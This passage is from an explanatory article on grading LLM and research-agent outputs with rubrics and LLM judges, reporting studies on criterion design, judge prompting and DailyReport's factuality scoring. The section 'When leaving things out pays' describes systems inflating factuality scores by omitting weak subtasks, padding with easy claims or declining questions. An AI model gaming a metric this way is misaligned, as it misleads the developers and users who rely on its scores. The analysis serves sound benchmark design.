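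The average number of criteria rose from 7.4 to about 20. Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o choose the better of two responses on JudgeBench, a set of hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and on PPE, a set of human preferences from Chatbot Arena.

| Rubric given to GPT-4o | JudgeBench, % correct | PPE, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Generated from the request alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
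| Generated from the request and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Refined, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 |

A poor rubric was worse than none. Most of the recovery on JudgeBench came from showing the model sample responses, before any splitting or filtering. Half of those samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and may have included correct answers that GPT-4o would not have produced by itself. Splitting and filtering added about 3 points on JudgeBench and 6.5 on PPE.

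The adjustment in step 5 rests on a formula for how often a weighted vote among criteria picks the wrong response. Let *μ* be a criterion's average tendency to favour the better response and *Z* the random error in its verdict. Under Shen and colleagues' assumptions, the chance of a wrong choice is at most exp(−*Q*/2), where

$$Q = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\, \mu_k\right)^2}{\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_k w_k Z_k\right)}$$

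Suppose two equally good criteria have independent errors, and each alone gives *Q* = 1 in the chosen units. Together they give *Q* = 2. Adding a third independent criterion raises *Q* to 3. Unless someone reduces its weight, adding an exact copy of the first criterion instead lowers *Q* from 2 to 1.8, because the copy repeats the first criterion's errors and doubles their weight.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, tested this adjustment alone by changing the weights while keeping the criteria and verdicts the same. The adjustment lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with one judge and raised it by 0.3 with another. The benefit Shen and colleagues found may therefore depend on their long, overlapping rubrics.

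Qian and colleagues also tested whether building a tree helps a model generate criteria. With a tree, the generated criteria covered 57.4% of the experts' criteria, compared with 52.2% for a flat list. When they repeated the flat method to match the tree method's number of model calls, its average coverage was 56.8%. A second judge put the tree 2.8 points ahead of these repeated runs. The advantage is small, and the team averaged the repeated runs instead of pooling their criteria. A pooled list might well have covered more than the tree.

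Their refinement method tests each possible split by having two judges score six responses of high, medium and low quality. It favours criteria that give the responses different scores but on which the judges agree. When the method chose revisions by these results alone, 17.8% of them no longer fitted the request. Screening revisions for meaning first reduced this to zero. On 750 of Zhang and colleagues' hard pairs, the two steps together raised average accuracy only from 48.1% to 49.9%, about the same as guessing. The full method did better on six other sets of pairs, beating a judge with no rubric by 1 to 10 points.

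Shen and colleagues' filters have a similar risk. A stronger model usually writes the better response, but its responses might also be too long, and step 3 could then discard a good criterion about brevity. Step 2 works better for comparing responses than for deciding whether one is acceptable. If all eight samples list the right universities, the criterion that checks for them can't help rank the samples. It still has to stay in the rubric so that a later response with the wrong universities loses points.

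### How faults show up in the data

A rubric can have faults that aren't obvious from reading it, but most leave some sign once people have graded or compared a few dozen responses.

| Fault | Example for the university query | Sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Nothing checks that the ranking is the 2026 one | Users reject a response that passed every criterion |
| Near-duplicates | "Covers every university's weaknesses" and "Omits no university's weaknesses" | The two verdicts agree on almost every response |
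| Criterion that everyone passes | "Discusses universities" | A pass rate near 100% |
| Requirement the user never made | "Puts the comparison in a table" | Responses that users prefer fail it |
| Backwards weights | The table counts for more than the list | A response fails an essential criterion and still scores highly |

None of these signs is conclusive. Two verdicts may agree because one requirement is a precondition for the other. Aich and colleagues give the example of a file that must be valid JSON, a standard data format, and contain certain fields. A file that fails the first check will usually fail the second, but the checks measure different things, so both should stay. Their test for a true duplicate is to remove one criterion and see whether anything changes besides the points.

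Two criteria can also be duplicates when one awards points and the other deducts them. One of Dhole's generated rubrics gives 10 points for advising an urgent transfer to a better-equipped hospital and deducts 10 for failing to stress the need for one. Each criterion looks reasonable, but together they make one piece of advice worth 20 points.

To test whether such faults can be identified automatically, Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics to produce 720 faulty versions. They then computed 17 measurements for each version, such as how many members of a panel considered each criterion essential. A simple classifier used the changes in these measurements to identify which of eight faults had been introduced, and it was correct 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics, was correct 56.7% of the time and recognized only 18% of the undamaged ones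 as sound. The comparison favours the classifier because it had measurements from the undamaged original, while Claude saw only one version. The method is therefore better suited to checking whether an edit has harmed a rubric than to inspecting a new one.

When the team merged separate criteria into one, the rubric's average relevance score went up because each merged criterion touched on more of the task. Picking rubrics by average relevance therefore favors the bundled criteria that atomicity is supposed to prevent.

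The same study reports that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. But the votes on which criteria were essential came from five personas played by GPT-5.5, so the finding is that a model's judgments differed from the experts' weights. With five votes per criterion, some of those differences may be due to chance. They are a good reason to recheck the weights in those ten rubrics, but they aren't enough evidence to overrule the experts.

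### How fine to go

Starace and colleagues kept splitting requirements until they thought an expert could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 leaves, with 69 to 1,963 per paper. Grading one submission with the model o3-mini cost about $66, or roughly 16 cents per leaf, while a human expert would have needed tens of hours. They expect less splitting to be necessary with more reliable judges, which can assess a broader requirement in one verdict.

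More verdicts also mean more chances for error. If a judge is right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get every verdict right on 60% of ten-criterion rubrics and 36% of twenty-criterion ones. Independent mistakes have less effect on an average score, because they partly cancel and each one moves the average less when there are more criteria. But if a response must pass every criterion, a flawless response would fail the twenty-criterion rubric almost two times in three. Mistakes with a common cause, such as a judge's tendency to overrate confident prose, don't cancel under either scoring rule.

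Splitting a task can also give too little weight to the most important criteria. In a flat list of twenty equal criteria, a response that fails only the most important one still scores 95%. Aich and colleagues found a similar effect in their expert rubrics, where a response could fail the lowest-weighted criterion the simulated panel considered essential, pass everything else, and keep 95% of the points on average.

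Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that even a few good criteria are very effective. With two human-written criteria, Gemini-3-Flash chose the better response 75.4% of the time, and with eight it reached 85.3%. With generated rubrics, its accuracy stayed at about 57% no matter how many the team sampled.

A split is worth making when a response could meet one half and fail the other, and the difference would change what a developer fixes or how far a user can rely on the answer. For example, naming a weakness and supporting it with a fact are worth scoring separately. A separate criterion for each university's weaknesses would show which ones a response skipped, but a single criterion with a verdict of 0.5 and a note from the judge would show the same thing with much less work.

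## Getting verdicts from a model: one call or many, yes/no or a scale

The same rubric can produce different scores depending on how the judge applies it. The grid for the university query has eight criteria, which a judge could apply in three ways. In holistic grading, the judge reads the response and the whole rubric and returns one number. In batched grading, it reads the same material in a single call (one request to the model) but returns eight verdicts. With separate calls, it reads the response eight times, each time with one criterion.

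Switching from holistic to batched grading changes the output the judge must return, while switching from batched grading to separate calls changes the context for each decision. Many comparisons change both at once, which is one reason their results are hard to reconcile.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source grading toolkit that makes separate calls by default to reduce the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also uses separate calls for its main results to reduce this effect. Separate calls cost more because the judge has to process the response each time, although providers often charge less for text repeated across calls.

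### When criteria share a prompt

Ideally, the verdict on a criterion would depend only on the response and that criterion. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested whether this holds in batched grading. The team had open-weight models grade the same responses with the criteria in separate calls and in batches. They also shuffled the criteria and added some from unrelated conversations.

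On medical conversations from HealthBench, with up to ten criteria per response, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 89% of criteria whether it graded them together or separately. But the changed verdicts were spread across many responses, so the full set of verdicts matched on only 36% of responses. Random variation explains little of this, since the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when they repeated a grading. The differences also grew with the number of criteria in the prompt. On science questions scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's batched scores differed from its separate ones by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight.

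One of the team's examples shows how a total can hide this interference. Qwen3-14B graded an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics. In separate calls, it gave the answer 3 out of 5 for comprehension and 3 for factuality. In a batch, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2, which left the total unchanged at 6.

Batching criteria can change a verdict without making it worse. With GPT-4.1's verdicts as the reference, batching lowered Qwen3-32B's agreement slightly, from 83.0% to 81.5%, but raised the smaller Qwen3-8B's from 72.9% to 77.3%. Other criteria can supply useful context. For example, a judge that has just checked the list of universities may detect that the weaknesses belong to the wrong ones. The team also trained models to make their batched verdicts match their separate ones. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of HealthBench responses with fully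 consistent verdicts from 22% to 34%, but lowered the batched verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1 from 77.3% to 73.1%.

### Yes/no or a scale

A yes/no verdict scores a near miss the same as a complete failure. A scale avoids this, but the judge then has to distinguish adjacent scores, such as 3 and 4.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested yes/no and graded verdicts on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with reference labels. Gemini 3 Flash gave the correct verdict on the one yes/no criterion, factual accuracy, 87% of the time. On four graded qualities, including helpfulness and naturalness, it chose the exact level 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time.

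These figures make the scale look worse than it is. A random guess is right half the time with two options and a fifth of the time with five, and being one level off is a smaller error than a wrong yes or no. Suppose a judge using a five-level scale is exactly right on half the responses, one level off on 40% and two levels off on 10%. Its average error is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.15 of the scale. A yes/no judge that is right 87% of the time has an average error of 0.13. The test can't show which format is better in general, because it had only one yes/no criterion, and factual accuracy may be easier to judge than naturalness.

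A scale is easier to apply when it describes each level, as the earlier instruction-following criterion for weaknesses does. Without those descriptions, 0.5 could mean that the output gives a specific weakness for half the universities, or a vague one for all of them.

Some criteria also need a verdict for cases where there is nothing to judge. If a response gives no facts to support the weaknesses it identifies, a judge asked whether those facts are correct has no good answer. Autorubric allows a "cannot assess" verdict, and the user decides in advance whether it counts as a failure, earns partial credit or is left out of the score.

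The range of the scale can also affect how closely model scores agree with human scores. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They allowed fractions on all three, so a rater could express exactly the same opinion on each. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and falls as more of the variation comes from differences between raters. The correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

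The 0–5 scale is a reasonable default, but the evidence for it is limited. Each benchmark contributed only 25 items, and on the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, the 0–10 scale produced the highest agreement. Agreement varied far more with the type of task than with the scale. With 0–5, it was 0.905 on whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.517 on MT-Bench.

### Scored examples

A prompt can also include responses that people have already graded. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this on students' answers to college chemistry questions, which teaching assistants had marked against yes/no criteria. With five graded examples, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human verdict 80.7% of the time, up from 78.0% without them. Adding the examples corrected 54 of its 819 verdicts and introduced 32 new errors. The toolkit balances passes and failures among the examples to avoid biasing the judge toward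 a pass.

The benefit of adding scored examples to a prompt depends on the model and on how closely the examples fit. Huynh and colleagues added three scored essays and some background on the assignment to prompts that graded one quality at a time. The example essays answered the same assignment as the essay under review and were scored on the same criteria. GPT-4o's agreement with human graders rose on all 13 qualities tested, but Llama-3.1-70B's rose on only five. On a separate set of instruction-following tasks, where the examples came from other tasks with other questions, they made little difference to either model's yes/no verdicts.

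Giving the judge examples is awkward for benchmarks like DailyReport, which has new criteria for every subtask. An example of a good film list will not show a judge what counts as a university's weakness. For that criterion, a useful example would be a borderline case, such as "living costs are high", a weakness that many universities share. Someone would have to write an example for each criterion that is hard to apply.

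### How capable the judge must be

A cheap model can be an adequate judge if the rubric contains the answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had two lower-cost models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and grade the answers, each at three levels of reasoning effort. More effort raised the marks for GPT-5.6 Luna's answers by up to 14.3% of full marks, but changed the marks either model gave as a judge by no more than 0.6%. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave almost the same marks as the cheaper judges.

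Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. Judges given the official answer but not the criteria agreed as well as before (an intraclass correlation of 0.888, compared with 0.880). Removing the official answer too lowered agreement to 0.628 and raised marks by an average of 7.4% of full marks. Judges still separated good answers from bad on a mathematics question they could solve.

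The university query has one part of each kind. Even a modest model can check the list if the QS table is in its prompt. The analysis of weaknesses has no official answer, so the judge needs to know something about the universities or be able to look it up. Lin's essays show why scores on such criteria need caution. The judges gave the six sets of essays nearly the same marks whatever guidance they had, and without human graders Lin couldn't tell whether the essays were equally good.

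Without an answer key, the choice of judge matters a lot. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, Gemini 3 Flash chose the exact label 60% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 51%, and the small Llama-3.1-8B 19%, and Llama's agreement was no better than chance. They also had two judges grade three research agents against the same 931 criteria. Both judges ranked the agents in the same order, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave OpenAI's agent 0.62 and Gemini 3 Flash gave it 0.77. A cheap judge may be good enough for ranking agents, but a claim that an agent meets 77% of its criteria depends on which model graded it.

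### Do separate verdicts agree better with people?

Huynh and colleagues expected that they would. They used GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B to grade two kinds of text for which human scores already existed: school essays, and models' responses to instructions from InFoBench. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order every pair of items. If *C* is the number of pairs they put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders, then, leaving aside a correction for ties,

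$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A tau of 0.5 means that the raters agree on the order of three pairs in four.

For instruction following, three experts had given each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about each requirement. The results went against the hypothesis.

| How the model graded | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
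| One overall score, with three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Separate calls | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Separate calls, with three examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |
| All questions in one call | 0.167 | 0.166 |

The collapse in the last row is the clearest finding. When the models answered all the questions in one call, their verdicts shifted heavily towards "yes". When they answered in separate calls, their mix of yes and no was much closer to that of humans.

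The gap between one overall score and separate calls is harder to interpret, because the two figures have different maximum possible values. The overall scores are compared with people's overall scores, and the separate verdicts with people's yes/no verdicts. Huynh and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as its verdict. Suppose people answered yes to 80% of the questions, and a model gave all of those a higher probability than the rest, with no two probabilities equal. Its tau would be only √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2), or 0.57, because the correction for ties lowers tau when the model ranks verdicts that people left tied.

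Huynh and colleagues give a fairer comparison in an appendix, using people's overall scores as the target throughout. Holistic grading stays ahead, but by a smaller margin. GPT-4o's overall score still reaches 0.536, compared with 0.474 for the share of yes verdicts from separate calls and 0.34 for the share from a single call.

The experts' own verdicts explain much of the remaining gap. Ranking the responses by the experts' share of yes verdicts gives a tau of only 0.534 with the same experts' overall scores. So a judge that copied every expert verdict would predict the overall scores no better than GPT-4o did with a single number. Huynh and colleagues suggest the problem is that the share of yes verdicts counts every requirement equally, which people evidently don't do.

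Results on the essays were mixed. On an argumentative assignment with a complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o's overall score had a tau of 0.437 with the human score. When it scored five qualities, such as organization and word choice, in separate calls, its taus were higher on four of them, between 0.452 and 0.497, and on all five when the prompts included examples and background. But Llama did worse on every quality than on the overall score. On the other two assignments, which had simpler rubrics, GPT-4o's overall score agreed more closely with human scores than any of its separate verdicts did, unless the prompts included examples and background.

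Separate calls did better than batched ones here too, though by a much smaller margin, with higher agreement in 20 of the 26 comparisons across the two models. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* also suggests that batches are hard for models. In this 2026 study, the best setup reached an agreement of only 0.321, where 1 is perfect, on essays that needed scores for six qualities at once. Agreement was highest on a set that needed one overall score, but the two sets also had different essays and graders.

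### Five methods and one prompt

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) reached a firmer conclusion in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. The RAND researchers compared five methods on four sets of texts that experts had scored: school essays, long answers about biology, logs of AI agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. One method put the original rubric in a single prompt and asked for a score. Another had a model rewrite the rubric first, and a third tuned the prompt automatically. The other two divided the grading. "List of items" made one call for each item in an expert's marking list, while "criteria decomposition" had a model break a general rubric into weighted criteria.

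In the headline result, a single rubric prompt reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scoring scale. This is little evidence about splitting, because the comparison was with weaker models using the same kind of prompt, GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus, an older model trained specifically for grading. Criteria decomposition also had higher error than the single prompt when both methods used the same model, which is the more relevant comparison. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the scale.

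| Judge | Essays, single prompt | Essays, decomposed | HarmBench, single prompt | HarmBench, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 38.7 |

The study's design could have produced this result even if splitting is a good idea. o4-mini wrote the criteria, and models often write poor ones. An algorithm then chose the weights that worked best on 85 synthetic examples. With o4-mini's criteria and the layout used for the final test, GPT-4.1 mini's error was 9.0% on synthetic essays and 14.2% on real ones. Dev and colleagues suspect that the method fitted the synthetic data too closely.

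The human scores also gave the single prompt an advantage. Experts had graded each essay holistically from 1 to 6, using the same rubric that the single prompt contained. For HarmBench, the target was how many of three people thought the model had complied with the harmful request. When all three agreed, the target was at one end of the scale, but a weighted sum of criteria can easily fall in the middle.

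The biology answers are a better test of splitting because experts had written the items and awarded one point for each. There, separate calls reduced the error for the three weaker models, most for Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 26.3% to 15.5%), and increased it slightly for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. Separate calls did worse with all five models on the DNA logs, so good items don't guarantee an improvement either.

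Both studies also used models that were old by the time the studies appeared, so neither shows how a newer judge would perform. It might handle twenty criteria in one prompt better than GPT-4o handled six, or it might grade so well holistically that splitting adds nothing.

### Judges that agree with one another

Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges in *Prosa*, a benchmark of 1,000 real chatbot conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 judged 16 models in two ways. The judge saw a checklist and returned either a single score from 1 to 10 or a yes/no verdict on every item. Both methods used one call, which makes this a cleaner test than most.

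The two judges that differed most gave the same rank to 7 of the 16 models when using single scores, and to 14 when using yes/no verdicts. After the team discarded about a third of the 12,920 criteria, including those that every model passed or every model failed, all three judges agreed on all 16 ranks.

The jump from 7 to 14 is good evidence that yes/no verdicts make a ranking less dependent on the judge. The perfect score is weaker evidence, because the team chose which criteria to discard using the same judges' verdicts on the same models. The team also reports that the filtering widened the average gap between neighbouring models by 47%. Most of that increase is arithmetic, because a criterion that every model passes adds the same amount to every total, and removing it spreads the percentages out without adding any information about the models. If all the discarded criteria had been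 of this kind, the gaps would have grown by 54%.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgments to future work, so the benchmark can't yet show that the shared ranking is the right one. Judges that use the same checklist also share its omissions. If the rubric for the university query never checks the year of the ranking, three judges can all approve last year's table. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the wording of rubrics made LLM judges agree more with one another, but not with people.

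### Accurate totals and useful parts

Much of the conflict disappears if we treat the accuracy of the total score and the usefulness of the verdicts as separate questions. Huynh and colleagues' instruction-following results and the RAND essays mostly concern how well a judge predicts an overall human grade, and a single holistic score is hard to beat for that purpose. But that score doesn't show a developer what to fix, even when it closely matches people's opinions.

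Good verdicts don't guarantee a good total, as the experts' own checklists showed. Judges can spot some faults only by considering the response as a whole. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Zhang (2026) in which holistic judges with detailed rubrics did better than judges of single criteria on tasks that required completeness. Splitting the task made it harder to notice what was missing. For instance, single-criterion judges might approve what a response says about each university's weaknesses without any of them noting that it covers only half the universities.

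An accurate total score doesn't guarantee accurate verdicts on individual criteria, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) studied the grading of student responses to online-reasoning tasks. Replacing one human grader with the best model did not lower agreement among the graders on 91 of 103 criteria. This is encouraging for automatic grading of individual criteria, but the model did lower agreement on the other 12. Such differences were less visible in the summed scores, so someone who checked only the sums could easily have missed them.

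A benchmark that publishes both kinds of score therefore has to test the total against people's overall judgments and the verdicts against people's verdicts on the same criteria. It can also get the two from different calls. For the university query, one holistic call could supply the score for ranking agents, and eight separate calls could show the developer what to fix. If a response gets a high overall score but fails the criterion for the list, a person should read it before anyone relies on either result.

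## Computing dimension-level scores when one quality depends on another

A response that never discusses the universities' weaknesses has no facts about them to check. The scorer could give it 0 for factuality on that subtask or leave the score blank, and this choice can change which of two responses ranks higher even when every verdict is correct. Han and colleagues leave the score blank and give a half-answered subtask half weight.

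### From claims to a factuality score

The judge scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 for instruction following and for rationality. The factuality score can be any value from 0 to 1 and takes five steps to compute.

1. A model copies out the claims that bear on the subtask's factuality criterion, with one fact in each. Every table cell becomes a separate claim. The model leaves out opinions, advice and causal conclusions.
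2. It deletes duplicates and assigns each remaining claim to one criterion, so that no fact counts under two subtasks.
3. It turns each claim into yes/no questions for a search engine. If a response says that a university rose five places, the checker needs its rank in both years.
4. A search system looks for the answers and also consults the pages that the response cites. It normally needs two independent web pages that agree, or one from an official or authoritative source.
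5. A claim is correct if the answer to every question supports it, and incorrect if any answer contradicts it. Otherwise it is unknown.

A claim that the checker cannot verify lowers the score as much as a false one. For example, the checker works only with text, so a true figure that appears only in a video lowers the score.

Unknown claims can be very common. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) sorted the claims of six models into supported, contradicted and unsupported. Unsupported claims were the largest group for every model on all three sets of questions. When GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies, evidence retrieved from Wikipedia supported only 13.3% of its claims. A search of the open web should confirm more, but a factuality score always depends partly on how well the checker searches. *Beyond Precision* reports contradicted claims separately, which Han and colleagues' formula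 does not do.

Han and colleagues average the subtasks' shares of correct claims instead of pooling all the claims. Suppose a response to the university query has a table with 50 claims, half of them correct, plus ten claims about strengths and ten about weaknesses, with eight correct in each set. Pooling gives 41 out of 70, or 0.59. Averaging the three shares gives 0.70, because the table no longer gets extra weight for having more claims.

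### Weighting by what the response delivered

Let *ins* be a subtask's instruction-following verdict, *fac* its factuality and *n* the number of subtasks. Instruction following is the plain mean, and factuality is a mean weighted by the instruction-following verdicts:

$$\mathrm{Ins} = \frac{\sum_k \mathrm{ins}_k}{n} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Fac} = \frac{\sum_k \delta_k\, \mathrm{ins}_k\, \mathrm{fac}_k}{\sum_k \delta_k\, \mathrm{ins}_k}$$

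Here *δ* is 1 if the subtask has a factuality criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The rationality score uses the same weighted mean, but over the subtasks that have a rationality criterion.

The table shows two invented responses to the university query. Response A covers everything but makes many mistakes. Response B gives an accurate list but discusses the strengths of only some universities and skips the weaknesses.

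| Subtask | A: instruction following | A: factuality | B: instruction following | B: factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| The strengths | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The weaknesses | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | (nothing to check) |
| **Dimension score** | **1.00** | **0.70** | **0.50** | **0.93** |

A's factuality is (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or 0.70. For B, the list has a weight of 1 and the strengths have a weight of 0.5, so its score is (1 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5, or 0.93.

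If the missing weaknesses counted as 0 for factuality, B would score (1.0 + 0.8 + 0) / 3, or 0.60, and fall behind A. B would lose points twice for one omission, which already lowers its instruction-following score to 0.50. The 0.60 would also mislead a developer, who would look for false claims about weaknesses and find none. The rationality judge's prompt has a similar safeguard, an instruction not to deduct points from a passage for leaving part of the question unanswered.

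In these formulas, the rationality score depends on instruction following but not on factuality, so a response that reasons soundly from last year's ranks can still get full marks for rationality.

### When leaving things out pays

B's 0.93 accurately describes what B wrote, but a reader who saw only the factuality scores would choose B, even though it did only half the task. A system can also raise its factuality score by dropping any subtask that is less accurate than the response's current average. For example, if A deleted only its error-filled list, its factuality would rise from 0.70 to 0.80. Answering such a subtask halfway also raises the score, but by less.

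The drop in instruction following, from 1.00 to 0.67 in this example, reveals what happened. When every subtask has a factuality criterion, a reader can combine the two scores by multiplying them, because the weights cancel:

$$\mathrm{Ins} \times \mathrm{Fac} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \mathrm{ins}_k\, \mathrm{fac}_k$$

The product is 0.70 for A and 0.47 for B. It counts anything a response left out as false, so it is a useful lower figure to report beside the factuality score.

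*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports the corresponding figures for short factual questions. With web search, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of 15 models on the questions it attempted, at 89.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro had 87.6%. But Claude left 22.2% of the questions unanswered and Gemini only 4.4%, so Gemini answered 83.8% of all the questions correctly and Claude 69.8%. Without web search, GPT-5 mini declined to answer two-thirds of the questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 49.6%, slightly higher than GPT-5.1's 48.7%, but it answered only 16.0% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5.1.

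Another option is to disqualify evasive responses. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests whether long answers stick to a supplied document, points out that a short answer can score well on factuality by avoiding what the user asked. Its judges therefore first decide whether a response addresses the request, and count it as inaccurate if it doesn't. Under this rule, a system can't raise its score by saying little, but the score no longer separates false statements from missing ones.

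Counting omissions as errors also encourages guessing, as Cheng and colleagues note, because a guess can raise the score but not lower it. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) uses a compromise on three of its dimensions, where a met criterion scores 1, a partly met one 0.5, an omission 0 and an error −0.5. A guess then raises the expected score only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. But the dimension score still mixes errors with omissions. On four criteria, two right answers and two errors score 25 out of 100, the same as one right answer and three omissions.

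Han and colleagues make an exception for honest failures. If a criterion requires a figure and the response states that the figure is unobtainable, the judge counts the instruction as satisfied. The checker then evaluates that statement as a claim, so the response should lose factuality points if the figure could have been obtained.

None of these rules deals with omissions inside a subtask. Jafari and colleagues measure both precision, the share of a response's claims that are correct, and recall, the share of relevant facts that it includes. They draw the list of relevant facts from outside sources. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would rank last of the six models on precision alone (28.6%), but it had the highest recall (44.4%).

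DailyReport has no separate recall score. A response that names one weakness per university and supports it with one true fact can score 1 for both instruction following and factuality, while a much richer analysis with one error in ten claims scores 0.9 for factuality. Padding a response with easy, true claims can also raise its factuality score. If five of its ten claims about weaknesses are correct, adding ten such claims raises the score from 0.50 to 0.75.

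### Seventeen systems on three dimensions

The 17 systems that Han and colleagues tested scored from 0.917 to 0.989 on instruction following, 0.612 to 0.835 on factuality and 0.662 to 0.933 on rationality. The table gives the scores for seven of them.

| System | Instruction following | Factuality | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.982 | 0.835 | 0.930 |
| GPT-5.4 in Claude Code | 0.989 | 0.813 | 0.933 |
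| Claude Opus 4.6 with search tools | 0.976 | 0.796 | 0.820 |
| Grok 3 Deep Research | 0.917 | 0.731 | 0.909 |
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 0.961 | 0.663 | 0.778 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 0.967 | 0.616 | 0.856 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 0.934 | 0.612 | 0.662 |

These scores are for models from early 2026 and before. The company Steel's rankings already list newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Mythos 5.

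Instruction following barely separates the systems, since 15 of the 17 score between 0.960 and 0.989. The scores are high partly because the judge doesn't assess whether the content is true, and because most of the systems were prompted to write a report of at least 2,000 words, which leaves room to touch on every part of the request. With scores this high, the cascade changes little. When a system delivers 97% of what users asked for, counting the missing 3% as false would lower its factuality score by only two or three points. The cascade would matter much more for systems that often skip parts of a task.

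Grok 3 Deep Research has the lowest instruction-following score of all and the highest factuality score of the five commercial research agents, so it could be a case of response B. However, its omissions can't explain its lead in factuality unless they fell mostly on subtasks with factual criteria. Multiplying its two scores gives 0.67, which is still slightly above the factuality score of the next-best research agent, o4-mini, even with no deduction for what o4-mini left out.

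Separate scores are most useful when systems have similar totals. The o3 and o4-mini agents have nearly the same overall user-preference score (2.42 and 2.40 on a scale from 1 to 4), but o4-mini is almost five points better on factuality and o3 is almost eight points better on rationality. In o3's citations, claims matched their cited sources at a rate of 0.858, but the sources scored only 0.550 for reliability. A developer should therefore start with how o3 chooses its sources, because it already reports their contents fairly faithfully.

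Six models ran both with plain search tools and inside Claude Code. In Claude Code, factuality fell for all six, while rationality rose for five. For GLM 5, the two changes nearly cancelled, and the average of its three dimensions went from 0.844 to 0.847, so anyone who looked only at that average would miss both changes.

Factuality may have dropped because the models relied more on the short extracts in search results. The agents' records show that all six models opened fewer full web pages in Claude Code, although three of them ran more searches. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only six models. Some of the drops were also just one or two points, and factuality varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the team repeated its evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro with search tools. A developer could easily test the explanation by making the agent open the pages it cites.

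Han and colleagues call factuality the weakest dimension, and it was the lowest of the three scores for 15 of the 17 systems. Comparing dimensions this way is less reliable than comparing systems on one dimension. A factuality score of 0.73 means that the checker confirmed about 73% of the claims, whereas a rationality score of 0.80 is an average of verdicts in half-point steps, and there is no reason to expect the two scales to be equally strict. Factuality was also generally lower on the analytical tasks than on the fact-collecting ones. The team suggests that agents make more unsupported claims on broad topics because the evidence is scattered. But the checker has to find the same scattered evidence, so some of the claims it failed to confirm may be true.

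### When one subtask depends on another

The cascade links dimensions within a subtask but does not link one subtask to another, even though Han and colleagues introduce the university query to show that an analysis of the wrong universities is worthless. A response that lists the wrong universities but is otherwise flawless gets 1 for instruction following on all three subtasks, because the judge ignores truth at that stage. Its factuality is 0 for the list and 1 each for the strengths and weaknesses, or 0.67 overall, and its rationality is 1. If a stricter judge gave the list 0 for instruction following, the list would have no weight in the factuality score, which would rise to 1.00. Han and colleagues address this problem only in their overall score, which gives some subtasks more weight than others.

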